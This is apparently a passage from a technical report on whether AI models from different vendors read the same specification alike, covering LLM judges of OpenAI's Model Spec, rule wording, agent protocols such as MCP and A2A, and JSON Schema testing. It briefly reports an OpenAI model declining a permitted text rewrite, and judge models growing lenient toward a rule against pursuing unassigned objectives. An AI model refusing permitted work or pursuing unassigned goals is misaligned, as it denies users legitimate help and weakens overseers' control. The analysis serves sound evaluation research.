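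Alternatively, models can look for gaps in the text directly, but they tend to report too many. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) gave models clear programming requirements and ambiguous versions of them. Only about half of the requirements that the models called ambiguous were ambiguous. If the two kinds were equally common, a model that called every requirement ambiguous would also be right half the time.

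More specific questions give better results. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (Dang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies standards for 5G mobile networks, which define message formats formally but explain in English how equipment should respond to the messages. Its tool asks a model to consider a particular message arriving when the equipment is in a particular state. The case is well specified if the standard allows exactly one next state. If the standard gives none, it has a gap, and if it allows several, it has what the paper calls a fork.

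The tool, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, reported 197 such problems. Two experts, or a review of existing network software, confirmed 185 of them. When two stronger models searched the same standards without this structure, only 46 percent of their 530 findings were genuine. Many of the others were choices that the standard leaves open on purpose, which the models reported as omissions.

Some of the problems had already led to incompatible software. Dang and colleagues found 60 cases in which two independent 5G programs behaved differently. In one case, which the standard does not cover, a command to end some of a phone's data sessions includes the number of a session that is no longer active. One program ignores that number and ends the other sessions listed, while the second program disconnects the phone completely.

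The researchers also ran the tool with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Only 5 to 17 percent of the gaps appeared on all three models' lists, and 46 to 72 percent appeared on just one, depending on how strictly the researchers matched the findings. An author who checked a standard with a single vendor's model would therefore miss many of the gaps that the other two could find.

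## Models from three vendors judging compliance with one specification

A tester can check many migration rules or 5G requirements by running software, but a reader must judge whether each response complies with a vendor's behavioural document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the full Model Spec to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had each judge the same 5,000 responses by OpenAI models to difficult questions. This comes close to directly testing whether different vendors' models read one text the same way, though the text is ordinary prose rather than a formal specification.

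### How often the judges agreed

Each judge explained its reasoning and then called the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, where "ambiguous" meant that the Model Spec was unclear about it. Zhang and colleagues counted a response as flagged if the judge called it non-compliant or ambiguous. Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the responses, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent.

If two judges applied the same standard and one was simply stricter, the stricter judge would flag everything the other flagged and some more. They would then disagree only as often as their flagging rates differ. The actual disagreement was much greater, as these percentages show:

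| Pair | Agreement | Disagreement | Difference in flagging rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5 | 32.5 | 12.6 |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4 | 27.6 | 11.6 |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8 | 23.2 | 1.0 |

Gemini and o3 gave opposite verdicts on about 1,160 responses, though an operator who saw only their totals would think they had applied the same standard.

Pairs of judges agree 72.25 percent of the time on average. Across all three judges, 40 percent of verdicts are flags, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52 percent. Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.7225 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which matches the published value. The match suggests that Zhang and colleagues measured agreement after merging the two kinds of flag. If so, two judges count as agreeing even when one's verdict is that a response broke a rule and the other's is that the rule was unclear, and agreement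 on the three original verdicts may be lower.

The study has no same-model baseline, so some of the disagreement could come from a single model giving different verdicts on different runs.

### Two disputed responses

In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum that avoided evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college. An OpenAI model wrote a detailed outline without either topic. Claude flagged the outline, judging that deliberately omitting well-established theories falls short of the factual accuracy the Model Spec calls for. o3 accepted the outline because its science was generally correct and it introduced no falsehoods.

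Both judges could accept that every sentence in the outline is true. They differ over whether "factual accuracy" applies only to what a response includes or also to what it leaves out.

In another case, a user asked for a full breakdown of a bank's loan-assessment algorithm. The model replied that it had no access to any such algorithm and gave a simplified example for educational purposes. This time o3 flagged the response, citing the "Avoid regulated advice" section. It treated the example as financial advice and criticized the model for neither saying it was unlicensed nor suggesting a qualified adviser. Claude accepted the response as educational material that revealed nothing proprietary.

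The disputed word is "advice", which could mean a recommendation to a particular person or any detailed explanation of a financial decision. But the part of Claude's reasoning that Zhang and colleagues print doesn't mention regulated advice, so Claude may have overlooked the rule. They checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to interpretation rather than oversight. The curriculum is a clearer example of differing interpretations than the loan algorithm.

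### One rule alone and among 57

A judge model is more likely to miss a violation when the rule is part of a long document. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models on a simplified Model Spec with 57 rules. In one of their 500 scenarios, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI system answers that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it received only the rule against regulated advice, but not when it received all 57 rules.

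For each judge, the violation rate changed significantly on 65 to 79 percent of the rules, and the judges were nearly always more lenient with the full document. Many of the largest changes were on style rules, such as being concise, but all six judges were also more lenient about a safety rule that forbids an AI system to pursue objectives other than its assigned ones.

Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on a whole set of rules with the verdict implied by its separate checks of each rule. The two conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 percent of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Random errors in the separate checks could explain some of that increase. A judge that wrongly finds a violation in 1 percent of checks would wrongly find at least one in 44 percent of scenarios with 57 rules. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it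 is better evidence that context changes how a judge applies a rule.

Two firms could therefore get different verdicts from the same model if one checks each rule separately and the other submits the whole document. Making the judge give a verdict on every rule before its overall verdict reduced the conflicts for three of the models but increased them for two, so it isn't a reliable fix.

### Questions that set two values against each other

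The responses that Claude, o3 and Gemini judged came from a larger experiment to find weak points in behavioural documents. Zhang and colleagues started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "business effectiveness" and "social equity". They drew 150,000 random pairs and, for each pair, had models write a question that made it hard to satisfy both values. They also had the models rewrite questions to favour one side, because a user with strong views is harder to answer. This produced more than 410,000 questions, of which about 300,000 were clearly distinct.

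Zhang and colleagues asked twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI questions that involve a tradeoff between two values. For example, when asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, Claude Opus 4 argued for fairness and GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. Claude Opus 4 then scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. A question's disagreement score is the standard deviation of these scores across models, using the value with the larger deviation. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 questions.

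Only OpenAI's five models are meant to follow the Model Spec, so a difference between Claude and GPT-4.1 isn't a difference in how they read it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the three judges to check the five OpenAI models' answers, and counted an answer as failing if at least two judges flagged it. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three groups, with these results in percent:

| Questions | At least one answer fails | All five answers fail |
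|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9 | 1.1 |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7 | 3.6 |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1 | 5.1 |

All five answers failed on 0.7 percent of questions in the group where the OpenAI models disagreed least and 9.7 percent in the group where they disagreed most.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these failures point to faults in the document, because five very different answers cover many possible approaches, and at least one should comply if the document is clear. In some cases they found that the document contradicts itself. For example, if a user asks for risky information that might have a legitimate research use, helping breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions, so no answer can comply.

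But hard questions might cause more failures of every kind. Among questions where at least one answer failed, all five failed in 4.6 percent of the random group and 6.2 percent of the group where OpenAI's models disagreed most. This small increase is within the sampling error. Disagreement is therefore a good guide to which questions are difficult for the models, but much weaker evidence that the Model Spec is at fault. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that training data and other influences can make models diverge.

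Models can also give different answers without reading the document differently. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed all five answers, which suggests that the Model Spec lets models choose whether to offer alternatives.

### What a majority vote hides

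A majority vote gives the same verdict whether the judges split 2–1 or agree unanimously. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.7225. In a 2–1 split, only one of the three pairs of judges agrees, so if s is the share of responses with a split, average agreement is 1 − (2/3)s. Solving for s gives 0.416, so the judges split on about 2,080 of the 5,000 responses.

Claude disagreed with both other models on 18.5 percent of responses, o3 did so on 14.0 percent, and Gemini on 9.1 percent. An operator who used only Claude would have reached the opposite verdict from the panel's majority on almost one response in five.

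The effect is greatest on the questions where the OpenAI models disagreed most. All five answers failed by majority vote on 9.7 percent of those questions, and on 49.4 percent if a single judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. So on about 40 percent of them, every answer drew an objection from at least one judge, even though the majority passed at least one answer.

The higher figure includes every mistake by any judge, so it isn't necessarily closer to the truth. The lower figure discards every minority reading, including any that were correct. If a tester publishes the split verdicts as well as the majority verdicts, an operator can examine the disputed cases.

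Changing the judge can also change a model's measured compliance. In *BMMS* (2026), models from three vendors judged the same 40 records to measure how often GPT-4o broke the strictest rules of its own specification. Anthropic's judge found 14 violations (35.0 percent), OpenAI's found 17 (42.5 percent) and Google's found 9 (22.5 percent). With so few violations, the exact rates mean little. OpenAI's judge was the strictest on OpenAI's own model, the opposite of what favouritism would produce. The three judges ranked the tested models in almost the same order, so the choice of judge matters less to a firm that only wants to choose the most compliant model than to one that charges a penalty for each violation.

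### Whether better wording raises agreement

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude. Five open models from Alibaba, Meta and Google judged whether responses in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to do so in more than 85 percent.

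The researchers then had a model reword five rules that were open to different interpretations. They measured disagreement with a score that is 0 when all interpreters give the same verdict. On one rule, the score fell from 0.265 to 0.027 after the model changed "must discourage and oppose torture" to "must not promote or condone torture" and made similar changes to the wording on slavery and cruelty.

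The new wording probably helped because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A recipe doesn't discourage torture, so whether it breaks the original rule depends on whether the rule applies to recipes at all, but it clearly satisfies the new rule. Two of the other four revisions also replaced a duty with a prohibition. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that never mentions torture might have failed before and now passes, so at least part of the gain in agreement came from changing what the rule requires.

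The result is also weak evidence about differences between vendors, because the interpreters were all one Alibaba model given 12 different instructions on how to interpret rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models classified real conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime, first using a definition about a paragraph long and then using a much longer document. The harassment document has more than 300 lines and includes exceptions and worked examples.

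When the models judged whether a user intended harassment, disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 24.1 to 1.0 per 1,000 conversations. Between GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus, it fell from 22.9 to 0.4, a 57-fold reduction.

These figures probably exaggerate the improvement. The longer document excludes several kinds of conversation, such as fiction with no real target, so the models label fewer conversations as harassment and have fewer chances to disagree. The sample for one category contained only 16 positive cases. Separate agreement figures for positive and negative verdicts would be more informative, as they would for the two models that allowed nearly every payment.

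A set of deliberately harmful requests provides better evidence. Models from three vendors, given the long document on non-violent crime, were not unanimous on 8.4 percent of cases, compared with 30.1 percent for three human annotators given the same document.

Berlin and Swanda examined a sample of the remaining disagreements by hand and found that in most, each model cited a real but different provision of the document. For example, a rule about slurs might count against a conversation that an exception for education allowed. A person could settle such a case only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, and the document's instructions on how cautious to be didn't settle that.

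### Whether a formal text would remove the disagreement

Suppose the authors of the Model Spec rewrote their rule on regulated advice as a formula, with r standing for any response:

`regulated_advice(r) → disclaimer(r) ∧ referral(r)`

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be too", and ∧ means "and". The formula settles points that the judges could dispute in prose. It applies to every response, requires both a disclaimer and a referral to a professional, and makes no exception for educational material. The torture rule would also have been clearer as a formula, because whoever wrote it would have had to choose between a duty to oppose torture and a ban on promoting it.

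A formal text can also include a default for cases its rules don't cover. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give the example of a policy that students cannot use AI for their homework. It is unclear whether this policy allows a student to use AI to quiz herself. A formal version could include a rule that everything not forbidden is allowed.

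A specification can reduce disagreement between judges by ranking rules that conflict. One user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and an OpenAI model declined. Gemini approved the refusal, citing a provision that lets a model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude judged it a violation, citing an exception that allows a model to transform text the user supplies. If the Model Spec ranked the two provisions, judges who agreed that both applied would have to reach the same verdict.

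The case against is that the formula doesn't define `regulated_advice`. The semantics of logic fixes the meaning of the arrow and ∧, but `regulated_advice` can stand for any set of responses. If o3 includes the loan example in that set and Claude doesn't, both can apply the formula correctly and still disagree. The predicate is like `div` would be in the SMT-LIB standard without its defining formula. The same is true of "harmful", "objective" and "against the user's interests".

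Evidence suggests that both parts of the problem matter. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two answers a short principle favoured. Verdicts from different models matched 73 percent of the time. Each verdict applied only one principle, so a formal way to combine principles wouldn't have reduced the disagreement. However, verdicts from the same model matched only 81 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement may come from instability within each model rather than differences between models.

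Clifford and colleagues then kept the principles fixed and compared two ways of combining them. In one, a model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, a program counted how many principles favoured each answer. The two methods also agreed only 73 percent of the time. Refining the principles raised agreement to 78 percent, and each figure has a margin of error of about four points. A formal text could remove this disagreement by specifying which method to use.

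A formal specification can also define its predicates. For example, it might classify a response as regulated advice if the response recommends a financial product to a particular person. Judges would then have to decide what counts as a recommendation, and further definitions would raise similar questions. Berlin and Swanda's 300 lines suggest that this process can remove much of the disagreement, although some cases remain.

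The definitions can rely only on things a program can measure, such as whether a response contains a particular disclaimer or names a particular share. Judges would then have almost nothing to dispute, but a model could describe the share without naming it, so the rule would miss some of what it was meant to prevent. Some vagueness may also be deliberate because, as Dong and colleagues note, it lets a rule adapt to technology that its writers didn't foresee.

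Authors can also leave a predicate undefined and publish decided cases instead. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends this for the principles that vendors use in training, arguing that no rule can fix its own interpretation. A ruling on the loan example would settle that case and probably others like it. Each judge would still have to decide whether a new case, such as a simplified model of how insurers set premiums, is similar enough for the ruling to apply.

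## Shared protocols and schemas in deployed systems

Agents from different vendors already share some specifications because they need common protocols to exchange messages and call tools. These protocols define the format of a message almost entirely formally, but they describe most of its meaning in ordinary English. Researchers in the 1990s tried to formalize the meaning too, but ran into a difficulty that language models have not removed.

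### Messages defined by beliefs

KQML, an agent language from the early 1990s, gives every message a type called a performative. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, give `ask` and `tell` as examples. An agent could report its share of a balance like this:

`(tell :sender A :receiver B :content "share = -4")`

KQML had no formal semantics at first, and the projects that used it developed incompatible dialects. Researchers later defined its performatives, or message types, by what each agent believes, knows and wants. Its successor, FIPA-ACL, came from a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, and had a semantics based on agents' beliefs and intentions. FIPA (2002) made its library of message types a standard. Roughly, an agent may inform another of a claim only if it believes the claim, does not think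 the other agent already has a view on it, and intends the other agent to believe it.

These definitions cover the performative and leave the message's content to a separate language, so two agents can follow every rule for informing and still interpret an integer division in the message differently.

It is also hard to test whether agents use the performatives correctly. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) describes conformance testing as deciding whether a program respects a language's formal semantics whenever it uses the language. Checking the grammar is trivial, but to check an `inform` message, a tester has to establish that the sender believes its content. Wooldridge pointed out that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs of FIPA's kind to a program. Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, similarly objected that there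 is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents with different designs.

Suppose two programs each store the entry "overdrawn" in a list named `beliefs`, but only one checks the list before it pays. It's unclear whether the other program believes the account is overdrawn. The same question arises for a language model with no such list if it says the account is overdrawn and then pays as if it were not.

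### Knowledge and commitments

Wooldridge's own solution replaces belief with a kind of knowledge defined in terms of program states. A program knows a statement if the statement is true in every state of the whole system that the program cannot distinguish from the current one. Suppose a program sets a flag only when the balance is negative. When the flag is on, the balance is negative in every state the program could be in, so the program knows the account is overdrawn. If a bug sometimes sets the flag when the balance is zero, the program no longer knows this, even when the account is overdrawn.

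Checking an `inform` message then means proving a property of the program. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) showed how to automate such checks with model checking, which searches the states of a finite system for one that breaks a rule.

The method is hard to apply to a language model. The model's state includes its parameters and everything in its context, so there are far too many states to search, and vendors of closed models don't let outsiders inspect those states. The definition is also stricter than honesty requires. Under it, an agent can only know what is true, so an agent that reports a wrong balance in good faith violates the semantics.

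*Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (Wooldridge, 2000) defines a semantics as verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. A trading partner is usually such an observer and sees only messages and their consequences.

Singh's alternative suits this position better because it defines a message by the public commitment it creates. A seller who quotes 12 euros a crate until Friday is committed to selling at that price to a buyer who accepts by then, whatever the seller thinks of the price. An auditor can use the messages and delivery records to check whether the seller kept the commitment, without access to the seller's program. Wooldridge's language also has message types for promising to do something or to refrain from it, which he notes the original KQML and FIPA-ACL lacked. But a promise in his language conforms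 only if the sender knows it will keep it, so checking it still involves the program.

Public commitments let both parties see what is in dispute, but they don't always settle it. The seller and buyer still have to agree on what counts as a crate and whether leaving it at the gate counts as delivery.

Neither KQML nor FIPA-ACL became a common language for commercial agents. According to *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), both stayed largely in research prototypes because they lacked internet-wide addressing, verifiable identities and governance. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on their dependence on handcrafted ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for a subject such as shipping. The languages' unverifiable semantics was therefore only one of several obstacles to adoption.

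### What MCP and Agent2Agent fix

The protocols that replaced them define much less. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an application built on a language model to outside tools and data. A server publishes a list of tools, and the application's client calls them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another.

Every MCP message is written in JSON, a text format for structured data, and follows an existing convention for calling a function on another computer. A request has a method, parameters and an identifier, and the reply contains either a result or an error. The protocol also defines how the two sides open a connection, announce the features they support, and close the connection. Each tool has a name, a description in English and a schema for its inputs.

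An A2A agent publishes an Agent Card, a JSON document that lists its capabilities, its address and how to authenticate. Every task has an identifier and moves through states such as working, completed, failed and cancelled. Two programs that have never communicated before can therefore follow the progress of the same task.

The models still have to work out what the task is. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the schema for an MCP tool called `book_flight` can require a destination and a date, but nothing in MCP defines what a booking includes or what should happen in unusual cases. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with older agent systems, in which tools had formal interfaces and agents used them through plans written by programmers. A language model instead infers from a tool's English description when to use the tool and what to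 send it. That lets it use unfamiliar tools, but makes its behaviour harder to predict and verify.

An MCP tool is often ordinary code, so a misunderstanding is between the model and the developer who wrote the tool's description. In A2A, both ends may be language models that have to interpret the same words.

### A valid exchange with two meanings

Suppose a retailer's agent sends a task to a warehouse's agent over A2A. The message contains the sentence "Reserve 40 chairs for collection by 6 November" and these data:

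`{"item": "CH-20", "quantity": 40, "date": "2026-11-06"}`

The two firms have agreed on a schema that requires a text code, a whole number and a date, so the message is valid. The warehouse's agent does some work and marks the task as completed. It returns the same data with a reservation number, R-118, which is also valid. The two agents could still understand the exchange as follows:

| Part of the exchange | Retailer's agent | Warehouse's agent |
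|---|---|---|
| "Reserve" | Hold the chairs, with nothing owed yet | Sell the chairs and set them aside |
| The date | After this day the hold lapses | After this day storage fees begin |
| "Completed" | The hold is in place | The sale is in the books |

If the retailer collects and pays for the chairs on 4 November, both agents' records will match, as they would for a hundred such orders. The disagreement appears if the retailer changes its mind and never collects. The retailer's agent then treats the hold as lapsed, while the warehouse's agent sends an invoice for 40 chairs and starts charging for storage.

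Schema validation could not have caught this, because the data are correct under both readings. A new field could help, such as `payment_due` with the permitted values `on_order` and `on_collection`. The firms could also define `reserve` by the commitments it creates: the warehouse must hand over 40 chairs to anyone who presents R-118 and pays by 6 November, and the retailer owes nothing until then. That would settle the dispute over the invoice, but "collection" would still need its own definition, as the undefined predicates in a formalized Model Spec do. Without one, it would be unclear whether a van that arrives at 11 p.m. on the last day has come in time.

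### Asking before acting

People often resolve such problems with a question. Yuan and colleagues compared 18 agent protocols on nine features, including support for clarification, for keeping shared context and for verifying that an action matches the request. They found mature support for sending messages and structuring them, but much less for establishing what they mean. Their ratings for three of the protocols show the contrast:

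| Feature | MCP | A2A | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message schemas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task or session life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial |
| Clarification | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
| Shared context | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
| Verification | Little or none | Partial | Yes |

Yuan and colleagues based the ratings mainly on official specifications and stated design goals, and they present them as an interpretation rather than a benchmark. The ratings show which mechanisms a protocol provides, but not how often agents use them. In A2A, an agent that receives an ambiguous task can ask about it before acting. In Yuan and colleagues' example, an agent asked for a flight to Springfield asks which Springfield the other agent means.

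The ambiguity in "Springfield" is easy to catch because any model that knows some geography will notice that there are several Springfields. But the warehouse's agent has no reason to ask what "reserve" means if only one meaning occurs to it. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, models filled open choices with the same default in nearly every run, which suggests that models often won't hesitate when instructions leave a gap.

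Confirmation has a similar weakness if the agent only repeats the request. The warehouse's reply repeated the item, quantity and date, which did not reveal the misunderstanding. A reply stating that 2,000 euros were now due would have exposed it at once, because the retailer's agent could have compared that consequence with what it expected. An operator could require such a statement before any task that moves money, whatever the protocol.

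Agora lets agents write a specification together. They negotiate in ordinary language until they settle on the fields, units and expected results, then record these in a text called a protocol document. Later messages identify the document by its hash, a short code computed from the text. If the same kind of request comes up often, an agent has its language model write a program from the document and uses that program from then on.

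The matching hash proves that both agents have the same text, but not that they read it the same way. When each agent's model writes its own program from the document, the firms have in effect repeated the Launch Interceptor experiment with two programs, and both may contain the same misreading. Before using the programs for real orders, the firms can test both on a large set of cases, including cancellations, and compare the results. Such negotiation is still uncommon, as only two of the nine actively maintained open-source protocols that Sander and colleagues classified let agents negotiate message formats while they run.

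### What JSON Schema settles

The most formal part of these arrangements is usually JSON Schema, the language in which MCP tools describe their inputs. Its meaning is easy to state mathematically, because a schema divides all possible JSON values into those it accepts and those it rejects. Here is a schema for one field of a delivery order:

`{"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "description": "Number of parcels"}`

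A JSON Schema that requires a positive integer accepts 3 and rejects 0, 2.5 and the text "three". The field's description doesn't affect these results, because JSON Schema treats it as a comment for whoever uses the data. But a language model uses the description to tell what the number should count, and a validator can't check whether the model counted the right things.

Even the formal part of a schema can be interpreted in more than one way. Draft 4, an older version of JSON Schema, does not count 3.0 as an integer because it is written with a decimal point, but draft 6 and later versions do. In recent versions, a field marked as a date need not contain a real date, because software may treat the marking as a comment unless someone configures it to check. Two validators can therefore give different results for the same value even if neither has a bug. A contract between two firms should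 name the version of JSON Schema and the optional checks that apply.

Vendors use JSON Schema for structured output, in which the vendor's software forces a model's answer to fit a schema. As the model produces text, the software can exclude any continuation that would make a valid answer impossible. Vendors support different parts of JSON Schema. If a schema sets a `minimum` of 1 parcel per order, a system that doesn't enforce `minimum` can return an order for 0 parcels, even if another vendor's system would prevent it. A system that doesn't support a keyword may reject the schema with an error or silently ignore the keyword. Ignoring it is worse for operators, who will think a limit applies when it doesn't.

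Counting the schemas a system accepts therefore overstates its coverage. If it accepts 80 of 100 schemas but produces invalid data for 8 of them, it has handled at most 72 correctly. Even that figure may be too high, because a system can also exclude values the schema allows. A system that always returned the number 1 would satisfy the parcel schema every time but could not handle larger orders. A tester needs cases that should produce a range of valid values as well as cases near each limit.

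Forcing an answer into a schema can also conceal how a model read the specification. If a judge has to choose between `compliant` and `non-compliant`, a model that would otherwise answer "unclear" has to pick one of them, and two models may appear to agree only because neither could give its preferred answer. Similarly, if the schema sets a minimum of 1, a model can't answer that no parcels are due. Running some of the cases without enforcing the schema, or adding a value for "unclear", would show how much of the agreement comes from the schema.

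### One protocol in ten official kits

Developers usually implement MCP with a software development kit (SDK) that handles the protocol's messages. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) examines how completely MCP's ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language, implement the June 2025 version of the specification.

Yang and colleagues counted 275 clauses in the MCP specification. Only 59, or 21.5 percent, are unconditional requirements. Another 78 are requirements that apply in certain circumstances, such as when a server uses a particular kind of connection. The remaining 138 are recommendations or options. They attribute this to MCP's need to serve very different agents.

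The count shows that two kits can differ in many ways while both conform, but the 21.5 percent figure does not measure how determinate MCP is. A conditional requirement also fixes what an implementation must do once its condition holds, and requirements of both kinds make up about half of the text. But a requirement can leave details open, and some clauses matter far more than others.

A tool that combined conventional program analysis with a language model flagged 1,270 cases in which a kit did not implement a clause, or 46 percent of the 2,750 combinations there would be if every clause applied to every kit. About 86 percent of the flags were correct, and the tool found about 87 percent of the real gaps. The false flags and missed gaps nearly cancel, so the total is probably close to the true number. Many of the gaps concern optional clauses, which a kit may leave out without breaking the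 specification.

These are differences between programs that developers wrote, and the study didn't compare how different vendors' models read MCP. An operator could mistake a difference between programs for a difference between models. If a kit never passes on a type of notice, every model that runs on it will appear to ignore that notice, though a model from the same vendor may respond to it correctly on another kit.

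### What conformance tests check

Conformance tests are meant to find such gaps. The maintainers of JSON Schema publish a suite in which each test contains a schema, a value and the correct validation result. Because the suite includes values that a validator should reject, a program that accepts everything will fail. For questions that JSON Schema itself settles, the suite is close to a complete check of whether a program interprets a schema correctly, limited only by the cases it includes.

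A test suite for a message protocol instead connects to an implementation, sends both correct and faulty messages, and checks the replies for required fields, suitable error codes and a permitted order of events. In the chair example, it could verify that the warehouse's agent kept the same task identifier and didn't resume a completed task. It would not check whether the chairs were on hold or sold. A simple program with stored replies and no language model could pass.

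Yang and colleagues report that MCP's maintainers invited them to contribute their tool to a proposal for conformance testing. Their method examines a kit's code as well as its messages, so it can find missing behaviour that a short exchange wouldn't reveal. Because the method tests the kit rather than the model, it would give the same result whichever vendor's model an operator connected to the kit.

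A test of shared meaning would have to follow tasks through to their consequences. The tester could give both agents the same set of orders, each ending in a collection, a cancellation, a partial delivery or a late arrival, and compare what each agent records as owed. If the protocol defines commitments, the tester can also check both records against the correct answer. Otherwise, a mismatch shows only that the agents differ.

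### Separating the software from the model

A mismatch in such a test could come from the models, the kits, or other software around the models. An agent product may shorten a long tool description before the model receives it, add its own hidden instructions, or convert a schema to a form the vendor supports. The two models may then receive different specifications, even if the operator gave both products the same file.

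The tester should therefore record the exact text that reaches each model and the model's reply before any software alters it. Where the vendor allows it, the tester can also swap one component at a time. Suppose two models each match their own earlier results on 96 percent of tasks when rerun with the same kit. If one model's results match on only 85 percent of tasks when the kit changes, the change of kit accounts for most of the disagreement. If the two models also match each other on 95 percent of tasks with the same kit, there is little sign that they read the tasks differently, and improving the kit will help more than changing the model.

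Software can also hide a real difference between models. Some clients reject an invalid tool call and let the model retry until the call fits the schema. One model may send a correct date immediately, while another sends "next Friday" twice before it sends a valid date. The final calls look the same, but the rejected ones show that the second model did not follow the schema from the text alone. If another vendor's client did not check calls, it would send "next Friday" to the warehouse.
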